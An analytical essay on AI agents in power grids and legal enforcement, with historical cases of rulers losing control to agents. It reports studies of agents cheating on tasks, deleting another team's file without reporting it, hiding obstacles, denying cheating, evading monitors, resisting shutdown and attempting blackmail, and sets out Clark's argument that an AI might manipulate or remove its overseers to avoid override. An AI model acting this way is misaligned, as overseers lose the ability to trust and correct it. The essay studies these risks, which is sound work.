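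Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and did not report the deletion. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

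The gap between the best and worst models is still far too large to be sampling error. A utility can therefore reduce this risk considerably by choosing its supplier carefully, if its software vendor discloses which model it uses.

Testing agents one at a time may understate the problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When that record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The example of 200 agents assumed independence, which could be badly wrong because one agent's bad behaviour might spread through a whole control system.

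In its own tests, published in November 2026, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

An omission could matter more in a control room than in an office. If dispatch software cannot read one power station's data and plans the day without it, the schedule may look normal, and the operator would then see no reason to use their authority to reject it.

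Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated may not help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI used another AI model to look for cheating. That model may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

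### Whether anyone would notice

*Monitorability* is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical national infrastructure among the settings where it matters. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, examine an agent's actions and written reasoning.

AISI's tests of new models suggest that monitoring AI systems is becoming harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For example, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps. The previous best was about six minutes, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Researchers also found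 that recent models are better than earlier ones at evading some monitors when told to.

Besides reading an AI system's written reasoning, a utility can compare the system's proposed schedule with physical measurements and with the output of a simpler program. Neither depends on the system's account of itself. These checks work best for decisions that the utility still knows how to evaluate.

### Models that obey the law

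In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should be designed to refuse to break a core set of laws, even when their owners tell them to. They warn about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals but indifferent to the law. Their proposal would give agents legal duties but no legal rights.

Noam Kolt and colleagues use the broader term *legal alignment*. In a 2026 paper, they propose that AI systems follow legal rules. They also propose that developers use methods of legal interpretation to help models apply unclear instructions, and use legal concepts, such as an agent's duties to a principal, as templates for trustworthy systems.

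Obeying the law is hard because laws can conflict. An emergency order under section 202(c), for example, may conflict with an environmental rule. A dispatch system that had been given the rule but not the order would refuse a lawful instruction, and one that accepted any claimed emergency would be easy to deceive. The system would need a way to authenticate the order and a person to consult when the law was unclear.

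Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not used the draft in training and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the code states Microsoft's intentions and is not yet evidence of how its models behave.

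Developers also publish rules on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec puts its own basic rules first, then the instructions of the company that builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, gives most trust to Anthropic, then to the "operator" that builds the product, then to users, though this is not a strict ranking. It also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to stop or correct it, even if Claude disagrees.

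Neither document ranks people by what they own. If a vendor builds dispatch software on a rented model, the vendor is the operator and the utility's control-room staff may be only users. If the two then disagreed about how to run a power station that the utility owns, the model would usually follow the vendor's instructions. The vendor can avoid this by telling the model to accept instructions from certified staff, and a utility could require that in its contract.

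Neither ranking gives courts a separate place. Both documents expect models to respect the law, but a court order pasted into a conversation is information to consider, and it could be forged. In practice, a court would order the developer, vendor or utility to change the system. This is consistent with Anthropic's constitution, which says that Anthropic's final authority over Claude's oversight rests on current laws and norms.

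Tests of older models show that their behaviour depends heavily on training and instructions. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) asked people and AI models to report dice rolls and tax-game income on someone else's behalf. When the instructions were plainly dishonest, roughly 25–40% of the people complied, while 60–95% of the AI models did. A specific ban on cheating worked better than a general appeal to ethics. The models date from 2024 or earlier and no real tax was at stake, so these rates probably do not describe current systems. But a company that replaces an accountant with software may lose an employee who would have refused dishonest instructions.

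Even a model designed to follow the law needs someone to check that it does. Christoph Winter, a co-author of *Law-Following AI*, argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI systems that people cannot monitor undermine accountability.

### Why a benign system might resist being overruled

It may seem that a system which wanted people to do well would never resist them. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that it could still treat human override as a cost. Suppose a system expects to achieve *X* if nobody intervenes. If people override it with probability *v*, and an override costs it *L* on average, it can expect

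*X* − *vL*.

With *X* = 100, *v* = 10% and *L* = 50, the result is 95. Reducing *v*, the chance of an override, to 2% would raise the result to 99, so any way of doing this would be worthwhile if it lowered the result by less than 4. The system could reduce *v* by behaving so well that nobody wanted to intervene. It could also make itself indispensable, or influence or remove the people who decide whether to override it.

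A system that valued human welfare would not want to destroy humanity, but it might manipulate its overseers, because small benefits to many people could outweigh harm to a few. Suppose it serves a million people, each of whose welfare counts as 1, and ten people can overrule it. Even if manipulation wiped out the overseers' welfare, the loss would be 10. If avoiding overrides made all million people 0.01% better off, the gain would be 100.

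Clark accepts that this reasoning fails if the system's goal forbids manipulating anyone, or if people are worse off whenever someone manipulates those who oversee a system on their behalf. A loss of 0.1% for each of the million people would total 1,000 and outweigh the gain. The argument also doesn't cover systems with incomplete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote *ShutdownMod*, has proposed building such systems to have no preference about when people shut them down.

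The most questionable assumption is that the system sees no corrective value in an override. Suppose a needless override costs 5, a justified one prevents a loss of 100, and a share *q* of overrides are justified. On average an override then helps the system's own goal if

100*q* > 5(1 − *q*),

which is true whenever *q* is above about 4.8%, or one in 21. Skilled dispatchers could probably meet that standard. Dispatchers who had not run the grid by hand for ten years might not, and a system that judged them accurately would have less reason to want their supervision. Keeping operators in practice could therefore make a well-designed system more willing to defer to them.

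The shutdown tests give the argument limited support. Models put the task first in 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the type of task. But a system that treated every override as a loss would have as much reason to resist a request with a valid signature as one without, and most models complied more often when they could check the signature. The models' stated reasons may also not be the real causes of the failures. Clark presents the argument as showing that an incentive exists and does not predict how strong it will be.

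Clark describes the end state as human authority "intact in form and idle in force". Infrastructure could reach that state through operational dependence, without any AI system planning it.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Laboratory tests can show that a failure is possible and what makes it more likely, but they are a poor guide to how often it will happen at a utility. Biyani and colleagues replayed programming work and did not execute the models' commands on the benchmark tasks. A dispatch system has different tools and instructions, and a manager can often end its process without its cooperation.

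Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. Artificial scenarios can therefore understate a problem as well as exaggerate it. Outside judges found the ShutdownMod tests based on developers' conversations harder to recognise as tests than those based on benchmarks, so the 1.4% failure rate on the conversation-based tests is somewhat more informative.

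Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving in ordinary use and rates 121 as severe. These reports add some evidence, but nobody has verified them, and no one can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents completed successfully.

Even perfect obedience would not be enough to keep people in control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. For example, dispatch agents that all stopped on request would pass a shutdown test even if the city then lost power.

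A utility could learn more by testing its own system with its real staff permissions. It could insert genuine and forged stop requests into copies of recorded shifts and check whether the software stops, reports unfinished work and leaves the operators able to continue.

Such tests cover only models that a utility can obtain. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Their concern deserves weight because they know things that outsiders do not, but it does not replace published failure rates.

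Earlier reporting supports parts of this account. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described concern among researchers in August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model and was adding safety practices for it. OpenAI has since released Astra, so such concern does not always prevent a model's release.

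A model may also stay private for ordinary reasons. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, a stronger system, but said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff still used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A fault in an unreleased model could therefore reach a utility through code or data the model produced, even if the utility never rented the model.

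## Legal enforcement that itself runs on automated systems

If a vendor refused to switch off a faulty dispatch system, the utility could ask a court to order the shutdown. People who argue that the law can prevent an AI takeover assume that courts and police would then make the vendor obey. But courts, banks and police also use software, and some of it may run on the same few AI models as the dispatch system.

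### Why anyone carries out a court order

A judge relies on clerks, bank staff and police officers to enforce an order against the vendor, and legal theorists have long disagreed about why these people obey.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the idea that laws are just commands backed by threats, since a gunman's demands fit that description too. He thought a legal system requires most people to obey its ordinary rules, for any reason, including fear. Its officials must go further and accept common rules about what counts as law and who may decide, so that they criticise a colleague who ignores a valid judgment.

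The economist Kaushik Basu pays more attention to officials' own interests. In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) he points out that a new law is only ink on paper. Police officers could always have stopped fast drivers, but a speed limit changes what people expect of one another. An officer fines a speeding driver because she expects trouble from her superiors if she doesn't, and they expect trouble from theirs if they ignore her failure. On this view, a law can produce only behaviour that people would keep up once everyone expected it.

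Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2012) showed in *What Is Law?* that shared expectations can deter cheating even without police. In their model, two buyers deal with a seller who may cheat. A buyer who boycotts alone loses a useful supplier without deterring the seller, so each will boycott only if the other does. The buyers may also disagree about what counts as cheating. To act together, they need a public source of judgments about when to boycott.

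Suppose a bank employee gains 1 by freezing an account if other officials back the court's order, but loses 4 if they don't, perhaps because the customer sues. If she thinks they will back it with probability *p*, freezing the account is worthwhile when

*p* > 4(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 80%. A judgment has force because it raises *p* for everyone at once. News that police have started ignoring judges would lower it just as widely.

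Leonid Hurwicz, another economist, used his 2007 Nobel lecture to ask who will guard the guardians. An institution's designer can set a penalty for cheating, but somebody has to impose it, and that person may take bribes. Anyone appointed to supervise that person may take bribes too. Hurwicz suggested that the chain of supervisors could end with people whose ethical standards make them intervene.

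A program freezes an account because of its settings, not because it accepts legal rules in Hart's sense or fears what the police will do. The expectations that matter are therefore those of the people who can change the settings, and there are far fewer of them than there were clerks who froze accounts. If an AI agent interprets the order itself, the result also depends on how its developer trained it, and models have a mixed record of obeying authorised people in tests.

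The legal theorist Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI is moving beyond the distinction between legal and illegal. An AI system is not a legal person and no sanction can motivate it, so he thinks applying legal rules to it is a category mistake. He also expects states to become less able to govern AI as they build it into their own work, and thinks authoritarian states are just as vulnerable.

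The first part of this argument is too broad. A dog is not a legal person either, but the law controls dogs through their owners. Tornado Cash's pools fit Veitch's description better, since they had no owner who could stop them. His point about states is harder to dismiss, because a government that needs an AI system to enforce its laws will have difficulty enforcing them against that system.

### Where software already acts

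Suppose a court orders the vendor to stop running the dispatch system and freezes the vendor's assets until it complies. The order passes through an *enforcement chain*, the steps between a legal order and its physical or financial effect.

| Step | What software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Lawyers use AI for research and drafting, and court systems accept documents electronically | The lawyer who signs |
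| Judgment | Some judges and clerks use AI to summarise documents | A judge, if anyone contests the claim |
| Service, the formal delivery of the order | Court systems automatically notify registered lawyers | A judge, if the vendor denies receiving it |
| Register | Some land registries complete simple changes automatically | Software in simple cases and caseworkers in the rest |
| Payment freeze | Banks' software matches names to accounts and can block payments | Often software at first, with staff reviewing the match |
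| Police or technician | Facial recognition suggests suspects, and utilities can disconnect smart meters remotely | A person makes an arrest, while a disconnection may need only a command |

In 2026, AI mostly advises in legal enforcement, while ordinary software with fixed rules makes many of the decisions. German courts use such software to issue payment orders in simple debt claims. The debtor normally has two weeks to object, and nobody checks whether the debt is real unless they do. In China, judges can find and freeze a debtor's money through a national network that connects courts to thousands of banks.

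Courts have already made mistakes with AI advice. The researcher Damien Charlotin has recorded more than a thousand cases worldwide of invented material in court filings. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors after their staff used AI tools. Both judges had formal authority over their rulings, but neither caught the errors before issuing them.

Automated systems that only advise police can also lead to the use of force. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a security video. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone.

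In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores borrowers, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision, rather than just advice, if a bank relies on it heavily. SCHUFA had argued that the banks made the decisions. By the court's standard, AI decides more at these six steps than the table suggests.

Having a human at every step does not guarantee scrutiny. In 2022 the *i* newspaper reported that magistrates in northern England had taken under four minutes to approve 496 warrants that let energy companies enter homes and fit prepayment meters.

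### Six separate systems or one shared system

Suppose each of the six steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others. An order then has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of getting through all six. If each office also has a manual fallback that works half the time, such as a clerk who telephones the bank, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole order 74% of the time.

Alternatively, all six offices could rent one AI system, which fails 10% of the time and stops every step when it does. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the courts issue 1,000 orders a day and that each failure lasts a day.

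| Arrangement | Average success | Orders that succeed each day |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate systems | 53% | About 530 |
| Six separate systems with manual fallbacks | 74% | About 735 |
| One shared system | 90% | 1,000 on nine days in ten, none on the tenth |
| One shared system with manual fallbacks | 90.2% | 1,000 on nine days in ten, about 16 on the tenth |

The shared system is clearly better for a single order, so an official who measured ordinary performance would choose it. But on the tenth day all the orders fail together, except the 1.6% for which all six manual fallbacks work.

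Even 16 orders is optimistic. With separate systems, staff at the first step have to rescue about 100 orders a day, but when the shared system fails, staff at every step have to rescue all 1,000.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting banks, airlines, emergency call centres and some courts the same day. The cause was obvious within hours. A shared AI system could fail less visibly, for example by reporting that it had frozen an account when it hadn't.

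The average is most misleading for an order against the shared system itself. A court would usually issue such an order because the system was already misbehaving, so the order would nearly always fall on the tenth day, when the chance of success is 1.6%, not 90%.

For half of all orders to succeed on that day, each manual step would have to work about 89% of the time, which would require well-trained staff in every office. Reducing the number of manual steps is cheaper. If a judge could telephone a technician at the data centre directly, there might be only two steps, and the order would succeed a quarter of the time even if each worked only half the time. Courts could also avoid using the same AI models as the companies they are most likely to have to shut down.

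### Australia's Robodebt

In 2015, the Australian government introduced Robodebt, a scheme that automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments. Its software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost the job and then lived on benefits. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. The government sent such recipients a bill and left them to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. It could also take the money from their tax refunds without going to court first.

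APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, notes in its overview of the later inquiry that the scheme broke the Social Security Act's rules on calculating income. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the software kept producing debts for other people. An appeal would have risked a ruling with wider effect.

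The people who forced a correction were mostly welfare recipients and their lawyers. The government had taken a tax refund of about A$1,700 from Deanna Amato. She sued with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action the same month. The scheme ended in 2020. In the 2023 statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia put the number of victims at more than 500,000 and accused ministers of dismissing concerns for almost five years.

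The government settled the class action in November 2020. It agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected and to pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline from The Conversation. Including unpaid debts, the unlawful claims came to A$1.76 billion.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then heard 115 witnesses. In its July 2023 report, the commission called income averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). It also uncovered evidence that senior officials had misused their legal authority. Gordon Legal appealed against the first settlement, and the Australian broadcaster SBS reports that this led to a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action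 settlement*.

RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, put the total cost at A$2.4 billion. About A$1 billion of that is debt the government stopped claiming. RNZ also reported that the inquiry linked the scheme to multiple suicides.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and people chose to keep it running, so it is weak evidence of what a misaligned AI system would do. It does show how much faster automated enforcement can move than the courts that oversee it. The software could issue thousands of demands a week, while courts took over four years to stop it and nearly seven more to approve the last compensation. As with the Post Office's Horizon system, the people accused had to find evidence to dispute the output of a computer that their accuser controlled.

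The courts eventually made the government pay. Amato's lawyers and the judges could work without the welfare agency's software. If the courts had used that software to decide whether a debt was genuine, an appeal might just have repeated the calculation.

### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

A government can also depend on a private supplier that limits what the government may do. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over such limits in 2026.

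According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

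On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to lift its restrictions on Claude. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. Although that label would treat Claude as dangerous, he also suggested that he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide it without the restrictions.

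Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. But the department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, as the company pointed out in a lawsuit summarised in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

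- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose whatever supplier it liked. The ruling was still in effect a month later, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, said the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

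The appeals court's decision lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court probably would.

The two courts also saw Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge at the Washington hearing in May called the model "a fundamental black box". In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin also found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access the copies that national security agencies were using, see what the department did with them, or enforce its two restrictions by technical means. But the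 majority's worry does not depend on a back door, because a supplier that cannot change an existing copy still decides how the next version will behave.

If Lin is right about the facts, the restrictions gave Anthropic a right only on paper, because the department could have broken them without Anthropic finding out. Yet the department spent months trying to remove them from the contract. Its lawyers and officers may have expected someone to hold them to the agreement, which is how Hart and Basu think law works. Claude's training could also have led it to refuse some tasks whatever the contract said.

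Nobody disputed the department's right to stop using Claude, but doing so took more than seven months. Palantir, a defence contractor, had built the model into Maven, a system that analyses intelligence. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (hronika.info, 2026) cites BBC sources as saying that the military was still using Claude heavily in late September to analyse data.

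The US Defense Department confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Claude. It had missed an end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

This is reasonably good evidence that a determined government can drop an AI supplier, even from military systems. But the department could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, and it came to depend on their models instead. Michael said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". If all the available suppliers had set the same limits, or their models had shared the same fault, the department would have had to go back to human analysis.

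### Whether officials should be able to disobey

Automation could make the law more reliable by removing the need for officials who might refuse to carry it out. After the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences. A judge jailed her for five days, and her deputies issued the licences. If software had checked the couples' documents and printed the licences, they would not have needed her cooperation. Automatic deductions from wages now bring in about 70% of the child support that US agencies collect, without anyone having to pursue parents every month.

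Automated enforcement partly answers Hurwicz's question of who will guard the guardians, because software can't take a bribe or do a favour for a friend. But the people who can change its settings can do both, so somebody still has to oversee them.

The opposite worry is that automation removes officials who sometimes protect citizens by refusing to act. In September 1972 a White House lawyer gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of about 490 supporters of President Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked it in a safe. If a program had selected taxpayers for audit, uploading the list would have been enough to start the investigations.

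*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches advanced AI, considers an extreme version of this worry. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that AI could reduce states' need for their citizens. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys military robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The scenarios assume AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design.

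Requiring more people to carry out an order makes lawful enforcement less reliable, but it also makes unlawful orders harder to carry out. If an unlawful order needs six officials and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 47%. If a single administrator can carry it out with software, the chance of refusal is only 10%.

Whether that protection is worth keeping depends on the kind of order. Suppose officials receive 10,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful, and they block half of the unlawful orders and 5% of the lawful ones. Replacing them with perfectly obedient software would carry out 495 more lawful orders and 50 more unlawful ones. The software would do less harm overall only if carrying out an unlawful order is less than about ten times as harmful as blocking a lawful one. Parking fines probably meet that condition, but orders to arrest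 people or close their bank accounts may not.

German administrative law similarly allows a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and officials would have had no discretion in making it.

However, discretion does little good if officials don't use it. Robodebt ran for years even though many people knew it was probably unlawful.

Developers could instead build the refusal into the software. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law even when their leaders tell them to break it. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single developer's hidden loyalties or faults affect every system. Michael also wanted several suppliers, but to keep up with the best models.

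The appeals court's ruling makes this harder in the United States. If a supplier's openly stated limits can count as a security risk, suppliers that want government contracts have a reason to offer systems that refuse less. A democratic argument for that result is that voters can remove a president but did not elect Anthropic. But officials, judges or voters would then have to stop a president's unlawful order, and the president would need fewer officials to carry it out.

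## Rulers and owners who kept their title and lost their power

Long before software existed, rulers depended on other people to run their governments, and some lost control to those people. Their history is a test of the claim that a recognised title keeps its holder in charge. In each case below, someone held a title that others recognised and came to rely on someone else to do the work. The cases can show how control passes and what prevents it, but not how often it happens, because historians write more about dynasties that lost their kingdoms than about those that kept control of their officials.

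### The Merovingian kings and their mayors

The Merovingian family ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. The chief officer of their court was the mayor of the palace. Einhard writes in *The Life of Charlemagne* that the last kings had only a title, long hair, one country estate with a small income, and an allowance that the mayor paid at his discretion. The king received ambassadors and gave them answers that others had suggested. The mayor ran the government and the wars, and by the eighth century the office passed from father to son.

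Einhard had a reason to make the old kings look useless, because he served Charlemagne, whose father, the mayor Pepin, had taken their throne. In *Regibus solo nomine regnantibus*, Yaniv Fox (2023) takes later historians' adoption of the new dynasty's point of view as a sign that its propaganda succeeded. The historian Ian Wood finds several strong kings in the later seventh century and thinks royal authority became insignificant only from 719, which would mean the kings held their title without power for about 32 years.

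The mayors still found the royal title useful. When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty. After Charles died, his sons faced revolts, and in 743 they made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king. Wood suggests that the mayors' family thought it needed a Merovingian king to legitimize its power and limit opposition from other nobles.

According to Frankish annals written decades later, Pepin sought legitimacy from the pope by asking whether it was right for kings to have no power. The annals say the pope replied that the man who held power should have the title. Pepin became king in 751 and sent Childeric to a monastery.

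### The Mughal emperors and the East India Company

The Mughal emperors of India tried to prevent this kind of loss by appointing two senior officers in each province. Banglapedia's *Diwani* explains that the *nazim* governed the province, while the *diwan* collected the revenue and could send it to the emperor without consulting the nazim. This check disappeared in Bengal in the first half of the eighteenth century. The governors became independent and made the diwan their own employee, and the emperor was too weak to send a new diwan.

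The English East India Company defeated Emperor Shah Alam and his allies at Buxar in October 1764. The following August he made the Company diwan of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. These were his richest provinces, but *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* points out that he controlled none of them at the time. The Company already had an army in Bengal, and the grant gave it a lawful claim to the revenue. In 1772 it dismissed its Indian deputy and took over the revenue administration directly, then stopped paying the emperor.

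The East India Company went on using the name of the Mughal emperor Shah Alam. Frances Pritchett's collection of images includes a gold coin issued in his name in 1825, though he had died in 1806. Kaye and Malleson's *History of the Indian Mutiny* reports that Indian princes found the emperor's approval of their succession more reassuring than British recognition. After capturing Delhi in 1803, the British gave Shah Alam and his family more than £100,000 a year, partly to keep the French or the rival Maratha states from using his authority.

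British officials later withdrew the marks of respect one at a time, taking the emperor off the coinage in 1835 and ending their ceremonial gifts to him in 1843. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, conceded that the emperor's existence "could never really endanger us", though he still wanted to abolish the title. But in May 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army rebelled, marched to Delhi and proclaimed the elderly Bahadur Shah their sovereign. The British recaptured the city in September, tried him for treason and exiled him, ending the title 93 years after the grant of 1765.

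Buckler (1922), in *The Political Theory of the Indian Mutiny*, argued that the emperor had remained the Company's lawful overlord, which made the Company the real mutineer. A hostile reviewer in *Indian Antiquary* answered that Mughal power had disappeared after 1761 and that legal quibbling could not change this. Buckler was describing formal authority and the reviewer effective control, so their claims only partly conflict. Ray and Chaudhuri credit Buckler with showing that the rebels saw themselves as restoring a lawful ruler. The title united the rebels but gave Bahadur Shah little command over them.

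### Japan's emperors under the shoguns

Japan's emperors kept their title without governing for far longer. *Documents Relative to the Passing of the Old Regime, 1869-1870* includes a memorandum that the shogun's council prepared for foreign diplomats in 1867. In it, the council claimed that the emperors had entrusted all powers of "land, wealth, arms, and law" to military houses more than 680 years earlier. The shogun, Japan's military ruler, was then fighting for political survival, so his council had a reason to make his authority look old and complete.

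Historians describe a slow shift of power from Japan's imperial court to its warriors. According to Jeffrey Mass's *The Kamakura bakufu* (2008), warriors had managed estates and policed the countryside since the tenth century, so they were running much of local government before they had a national one. Mass's *Introduction* to a book on the period explains that the first shoguns and the court ruled side by side, and that the shoguns' system absorbed the older one only gradually. Two emperors tried to reverse this by force. The retired emperor Go-Toba lost a war in 1221. Go-Daigo regained power in 1333 with the help of warriors, but one of them drove him out three years later.

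Engelsberg Ideas' *A global history of power* describes how the Tokugawa shoguns restricted the emperor's movements in 1615 and made senior court appointments subject to their approval. They also paid for the court. Yamaguchi Kazuo's *Kinsei Nihon Seiji-shi to Chotei* (2017) revises the view that the court simply resented the shoguns' control, citing a 1732 prayer in which the retired emperor Reigen hoped for the court's restoration but placed his trust in the shogun as well as the gods. The shoguns benefited too, because each new one received his appointment from the emperor.

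The emperor's title became useful to the shogun's enemies after Western powers forced Japan to open its ports. The last shogun returned his authority to the throne on 9 November 1867, and the proclamation in *Establishment of the Meiji Government, 1868* abolished his office on 3 January 1868.

The new government was poor. It directly controlled land assessed at 7.5 million *koku* of rice a year (a koku fed one person for roughly a year), out of more than 30 million nationwide. It won the civil war that followed with the armies of regional lords, above all those of Satsuma and Chōshū. Four lords offered their lands to the government in 1869, and it abolished the remaining domains in 1871. Payments to the old ruling class still took nearly 30% of its revenue in 1876.

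Even this revival gave the emperor little personal control. He was 15 when it began, and the men who had brought down the shogun made most of the decisions in his name.

### Officials, managers and generals who stayed subordinate

Most governments depend on officials who know far more than their superiors. The sociologist Max Weber compared a minister facing trained civil servants to an amateur facing experts. But he observed that a bureaucracy will readily work for whoever takes control of it, including an occupying enemy.

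British ministers have relied on a permanent civil service since the nineteenth century, and elections still change what it does. Parliament votes the money for officials' pay, and an independent auditor checks their accounts. The Treasury challenges other departments' spending, and judges can overturn decisions. Other qualified people can usually fill a post. Officials can still steer or delay a minister, as the politician Richard Crossman complained in his diaries of the 1960s, but they have not made themselves impossible to dismiss.

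China's Qing emperors barred officials from serving in their home provinces and moved them regularly. But during the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, the court let provincial leaders raise armies and pay for them with new local taxes. Franz Michael thought this shifted power permanently to the provinces, while Kwang-Ching Liu argued that the court kept real control because it could still appoint and transfer governors. Zeng Guofan, who led the most important of these armies, disbanded most of it after victory. Letting the same leaders control both revenue and troops was dangerous, but the emperor did not immediately lose his throne.

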